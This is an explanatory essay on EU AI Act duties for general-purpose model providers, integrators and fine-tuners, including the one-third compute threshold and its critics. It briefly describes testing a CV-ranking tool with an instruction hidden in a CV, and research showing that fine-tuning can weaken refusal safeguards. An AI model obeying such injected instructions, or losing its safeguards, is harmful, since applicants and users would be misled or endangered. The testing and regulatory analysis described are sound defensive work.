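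A provider of a general-purpose model now has to agree in writing on what help it will give whenever its model is part of someone else's high-risk system. Article 25(4) does not prescribe particular documents, settle what happens if the two sides cannot agree, or oblige A to accept B as a customer. If A's API terms ban recruitment tools, B would breach them and could hardly expect A's help. C might also try to rely on Article 25(4), since it covers suppliers of AI systems and has no exception for those that exclude high-risk uses. But that reading would make A's exclusion under Article 25(2) nearly worthless, so a court might well reject it.

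Article 25(4) works worst for open weights, because its exception for free and open-source tools does not extend to general-purpose AI models. A developer that is exempt from Article 53(1)(b) would therefore still need a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on its weights, including firms it has never heard of. Without an agreement, those firms would also be in breach, because the duty binds both sides. A court could avoid this by holding that a developer who merely publishes weights does not "supply" them to anyone in particular, or by accepting the licence as the agreement. However, a standard licence would rarely specify any assistance.

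The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of finable breaches in Article 99(4). The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. These fines are separate from those for breaches of Chapter V. National authorities would normally impose them, so a model developer could answer to a national authority over its agreement with B and to the Commission over its documentation. No such fine is possible before 2 December 2027.

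### What B receives and what it lacks

Suppose model provider A allows recruitment tools on its API and gives integrator B all the information listed in Annex XII. The table compares that information with the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15.

| Requirement | What Annex XII supplies | What B still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended tasks; acceptable use policy | Known failure modes; effects on different groups of applicants |
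| Data governance (Article 10) | Type, provenance and curation of data | Languages and countries covered; checks for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Architecture, formats and software versions | Test reports for the finished tool |
| Logging (Article 12) | How to connect the model | A record of the tool's operation, which B must build |
| Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Intended tasks; input limits | Accuracy in ranking CVs, and what lowers it |
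| Human oversight (Article 14) | Almost nothing | Ways for a recruiter to question and override a ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Maximum input size | Error rates; resistance to manipulated CVs |

Many of these gaps are not A's fault. A has probably never tested its model on ranking applicants for shop or office jobs, so a stricter disclosure duty would not produce the test results B needs. Logging and human oversight depend on how B designs the tool. Only A can supply information about the model's training, known weaknesses and upcoming changes.

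Data governance is the hardest requirement to assess. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data if a system uses "techniques involving the training of AI models with data". For other systems, the criteria apply only to testing data. B trained nothing, but its tool depends on a model that A trained. If the full criteria apply to A's training data, B cannot show compliance using the Annex XII information, and the most relevant fields in the Code's form are for authorities only. If the lighter rule applies, B can comply largely on its own. The lighter reading is more workable, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 10 for bias that the tool inherits from the model's training.

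### What B can do about it

B can start by asking A for the missing facts. By default, A does not have to give B the information in the fields reserved for authorities, but the Code does not prevent A from sharing it. Requests work best if B ties them to a particular duty. For example, B could ask which languages the training data covers because B must tell its customers where the tool performs poorly.

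B should also put its needs into the contract now, before Article 25(4) applies. Annex XII does not require A to give advance notice of changes, but a new version of the model could invalidate B's tests. B could ask for a notice period, continued access to a fixed version while it retests, and the results of A's own evaluations. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements. Without them, a small firm that buys access on standard terms has little bargaining power.

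B must do its own testing for its specific use. It can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, or hide an instruction in a CV to see whether the model follows it. If synthetic or anonymised data is not enough to detect bias, Article 4a allows B to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin under strict safeguards.

If A refuses to supply the documentation, B can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, provides a template. B must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint. Article 89(2) refers to infringements of the Act generally, but through this channel the Commission accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A dispute over a written agreement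 under Article 25(4) would have to go elsewhere, normally to a national authority.

A downstream provider takes a risk when it complains about its own supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in the marketing trade press, points out that the supplier can gain access to the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. The complainant also has few procedural rights. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must hear a downstream provider before closing proceedings that began with that provider's complaint, but it doesn't have to open proceedings.

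### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to take measures such as recalling a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

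According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the Office now expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. It is unclear whether the Office asked about the file for integrators. "Necessary documentation" would include it, but the file that providers prepare for the authorities is the more obvious subject of such a request.

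For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, integrators may have to wait for the documentation until 2 August 2027, the deadline in Article 111(3). The European Commission applies this deadline to such a model throughout its lifecycle, so the deadline may also cover a recent version that comes from the same pre-training run as an old one. B should therefore ask when the underlying model first went on the EU market, not only when A released the current version. B's own high-risk duties start four months after the deadline, which leaves little time for testing if the documentation doesn't arrive until the deadline.

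## When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

If prompts alone don't make A's model good enough at reading CVs, Integrator B may decide to fine-tune it, which means training it further on B's own examples. Under Recital 97, models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and the provider of a new model has duties under Chapter V. But no article of the Act specifies how much a firm has to change a model before becoming the provider of a new one.

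Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm that changes another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Section 3.2 of the guidelines has the most detailed explanation of this rule. The Commission refers to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

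### The one-third criterion

Since a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. It considers a modifier to be a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

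The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that authorities and integrators need to know about it. Such a modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the public summary of training content. These reasons don't explain why the fraction is a third rather than, say, a tenth, and the guidelines cite no experiments to support it.

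The threshold is relative because training on a given dataset takes more compute the more parameters a model has. Under a fixed threshold, fine-tuning on the same dataset could make a firm the provider of a large model but not of a small one. With a relative threshold and ordinary fine-tuning, the number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier becomes a provider roughly when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

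This rule treats large and small models alike, but its effect depends on how much data the original developer used for training. The guidelines' annex describes one model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, and another with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. A firm that trained each on 5 trillion extra tokens would become the provider of the first but not the second.

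The one-third figure was already in the consultation draft of April 2025. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, the final version makes explicit that the threshold applies only to downstream firms and that a firm modifying a model has duties only for its modification. The threshold therefore never applies to the original developer's own further training, however much compute it uses.

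The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines since. In May 2026, the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on these models to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 compute threshold, so the dates are probably mistakes. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions, which, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, discuss how duties change with the level of modification and with control over the resulting system.

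### Working out the figures

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token makes the criterion easy to apply. Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and B fine-tunes it on a million CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens. The last column of the table converts compute into hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, using the annex's assumptions of a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation.

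| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 million |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 million |
| Fallback threshold | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| B's fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 240 |

B's fine-tuning uses about 0.007% of the original model's training compute, so B could repeat it thousands of times before approaching the one-third threshold. Even under the fallback threshold, B would use just over 1% of the amount. Training only an adapter would take somewhat less compute, because B would not have to calculate updates for the model's own weights.

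If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold for this model is 63 times lower. The fallback in effect assumes that the original is the smallest model in its class, so within each class the reduction is greater for larger models. The threshold is almost 100 times lower for a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, but only five times lower for a model with systemic risk trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

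The fallback may apply fairly often, because the Code of Practice's documentation form marks the training compute figure as information for the authorities only, and Annex XII doesn't require developers to tell integrators the number of training tokens. But if the developer has published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the modifier must estimate the compute from them and can't use the fallback instead. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the modifier believes to be accurate within 30%, provided the modifier documents its assumptions. A firm near the threshold should therefore ask the developer for the training compute figure and keep the reply.

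### What counts as training compute

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, the firm must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a firm generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs.

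The difference matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a firm trains on 10 of every 100 attempts, counting the compute used to generate all 100 as well as the updates gives a total more than four times as high as counting the updates alone. The guidelines don't mention this case specifically, and one could argue that attempts contribute directly to updates even in the narrower sense.

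When a model is fine-tuned through an API, it can be unclear who has modified it. B might upload its CVs to A, whose servers run the training and keep the resulting weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and considers that control over the weights "may be" an important factor, which points to A. If so, the result would be another version of A's own model, however much compute the fine-tuning used, and B would not become a model provider. But B chose the data and the aim, and A may know very little about either, even though A would have to keep its documentation up to date.

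A contractor that fine-tunes the model on A's behalf does not create a new model either, because the Commission attributes that work to A. If B hires the contractor instead, B is presumably the modifier, since a provider can have someone else develop a model.

Distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate a more capable "teacher", is harder to fit into the criterion. The firm need not count the compute used to train the teacher. If the student starts as another developer's model, the firm can compare its own training with the student's original training. If the firm trains the student from scratch, there is no original training to compare with, so the firm is better regarded as the developer of a new model. It would be the model's provider if the model is general-purpose and the firm markets it.

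Merging, which combines the weights of two or more existing models, takes almost no compute. For models with systemic risk, the Commission includes the compute used to train all the combined weights in the merged model's total, but it doesn't specify how much of that compute counts as part of the modification. If a firm merges two models of equal size from different developers, the modification's compute is either almost zero or as much as the original model's, depending on whether the second model's training counts.

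### Duties above and below the line

Under recital 109, the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider should be limited to the modification. For example, it would add information on the changes and new training data to the existing technical documentation rather than document the whole model. The Commission applies the same limit to the copyright policy and the public summary, which need to cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the exemption for open-source models applies.

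If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier takes on all the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and they probably could not, because nobody can test the systemic risk of a modification separately from the model. The modifier may also lack the information about the original model that it needs to fulfil these duties.

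Such a modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Firms usually allocate compute in advance, so the two weeks may start before training begins. The modifier can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risks, for instance because the modification has left it far less capable. It cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

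The one-third criterion also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The modification uses 22% of the original compute, so the criterion does not make the second firm a provider. But the total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Act to presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the second firm as the provider on the ground that systemic risk has changed significantly.

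Some heavy modifications have no consequences under Chapter V. If B trained A's model so intensively on CVs that it could do little else, the result would not be a general-purpose model, so B could not be the provider of one.

If B's fine-tuning falls below the compute threshold, B still has its duties as the provider of the CV tool. Fine-tuning a high-risk system already on the market can also be a substantial modification, however little compute it uses. But B does not have to document its fine-tuning for other firms under Article 53. If B published its adapter and another company built a product on it, that company would have no right under Chapter V to learn what B had changed. If the product were high-risk, the company might be able to rely on the written agreement that Article 25(4) will require.

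### Does compute measure the right thing?

The main weakness of the criterion is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that downstream firms can increase risk either by making a model more capable or by weakening safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Firms can do either unintentionally, and the paper cites technical evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in this way. The legal test is whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, so it could cover weakened safeguards, but the one-third indicator would normally miss them.

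*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), also casts doubt on compute as a measure. It treats compute, cost and the amount of data as proxies that need testing against actual changes in behaviour. Different fine-tuning methods change a model by different amounts with the same compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Reducing the numerical precision of the weights takes hardly any compute but can also change how a model behaves. The study does not represent the Commission's position, although the European Commission (2025) says the series it belongs to informed the guidelines.

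Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure behaviour directly. One is to estimate the model's level in each of four cognitive domains before and after the modification, and add up the differences. If one level rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the distance is 2. The other is to give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compare their answers, with a correction for chance:

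agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here 1 means that the two versions always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracy would. The measures can diverge. If a modified model gets as many questions right as before, but different ones, its capability profile stays the same while its agreement with the original falls.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because they reflect broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. Under the one-third criterion, several firms could modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original compute, and none would reach the threshold even though the final model had changed considerably. Differences between capability profiles can add up over such a series, which would help with this problem. But the profiles can miss the loss of safeguards, because a model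 without them may be exactly as capable as before and only more willing to help with something harmful. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest measuring a model's propensities as well, but leave that to future work.

The study also does not offer a replacement that the Commission could adopt now. It sets no threshold, on the grounds that this is a policy choice. It proposes experiments to find out which proxies predict changes in behaviour, but does not carry them out. According to the study, direct testing will be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find good proxies.

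The Commission defends the criterion largely on the grounds that many firms have to work out whether they are model providers, so the conditions should be simple to check, especially for smaller firms. Its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

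The threshold is reasonable as a first filter, because multiplying three numbers is far easier for a small firm than running many tests, and treating every fine-tuned model as new would give the AI Office too much paperwork about trivial changes. However, the FAQ goes further than the guidelines by presenting the threshold as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, without mentioning that it is indicative. A firm below the threshold can probably expect the Commission to leave it alone, but a court could still examine the change itself.

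### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

If a compute threshold misses some risky modifications, one solution would be to give more modifiers their own duties. Williams and colleagues say this would let a regulator act directly against a firm that had made a model more dangerous, and would tell well-meaning firms what was expected of them. Even a light duty to register would let the authorities see who is modifying which models. The disadvantages are that modifiers are numerous and diverse, compliance costs burden small firms most, and a modifier may not know enough about the original model to find or fix the problem.

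The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications, for example by requiring it to test how easily fine-tuning defeats its safeguards or to restrict what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated firms small. But the developer cannot predict every modification and may respond by restricting harmless ones. The regulator would also have no direct remedy against a firm whose modification caused harm.

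The Commission's reasoning already relies partly on the original provider's foresight. It justifies full duties for large modifications of models with systemic risk by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" their effect on risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues give reason to doubt this, as they know of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

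Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers, along with duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. If these measures leave unacceptable risks, they recommend adding targeted duties on modifiers. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg instead propose sharing the work through joint testing of the original and modified models, a database of modifications and simpler options for small firms.

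The order that Williams and colleagues propose seems sensible for models behind an API, where the developer can screen training data and withdraw access. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't control modifications once it has published the weights. The case for regulating modifiers directly is strongest for these models, but regulating them is also hardest, since anyone can download the weights and the authorities may not know who has changed them.
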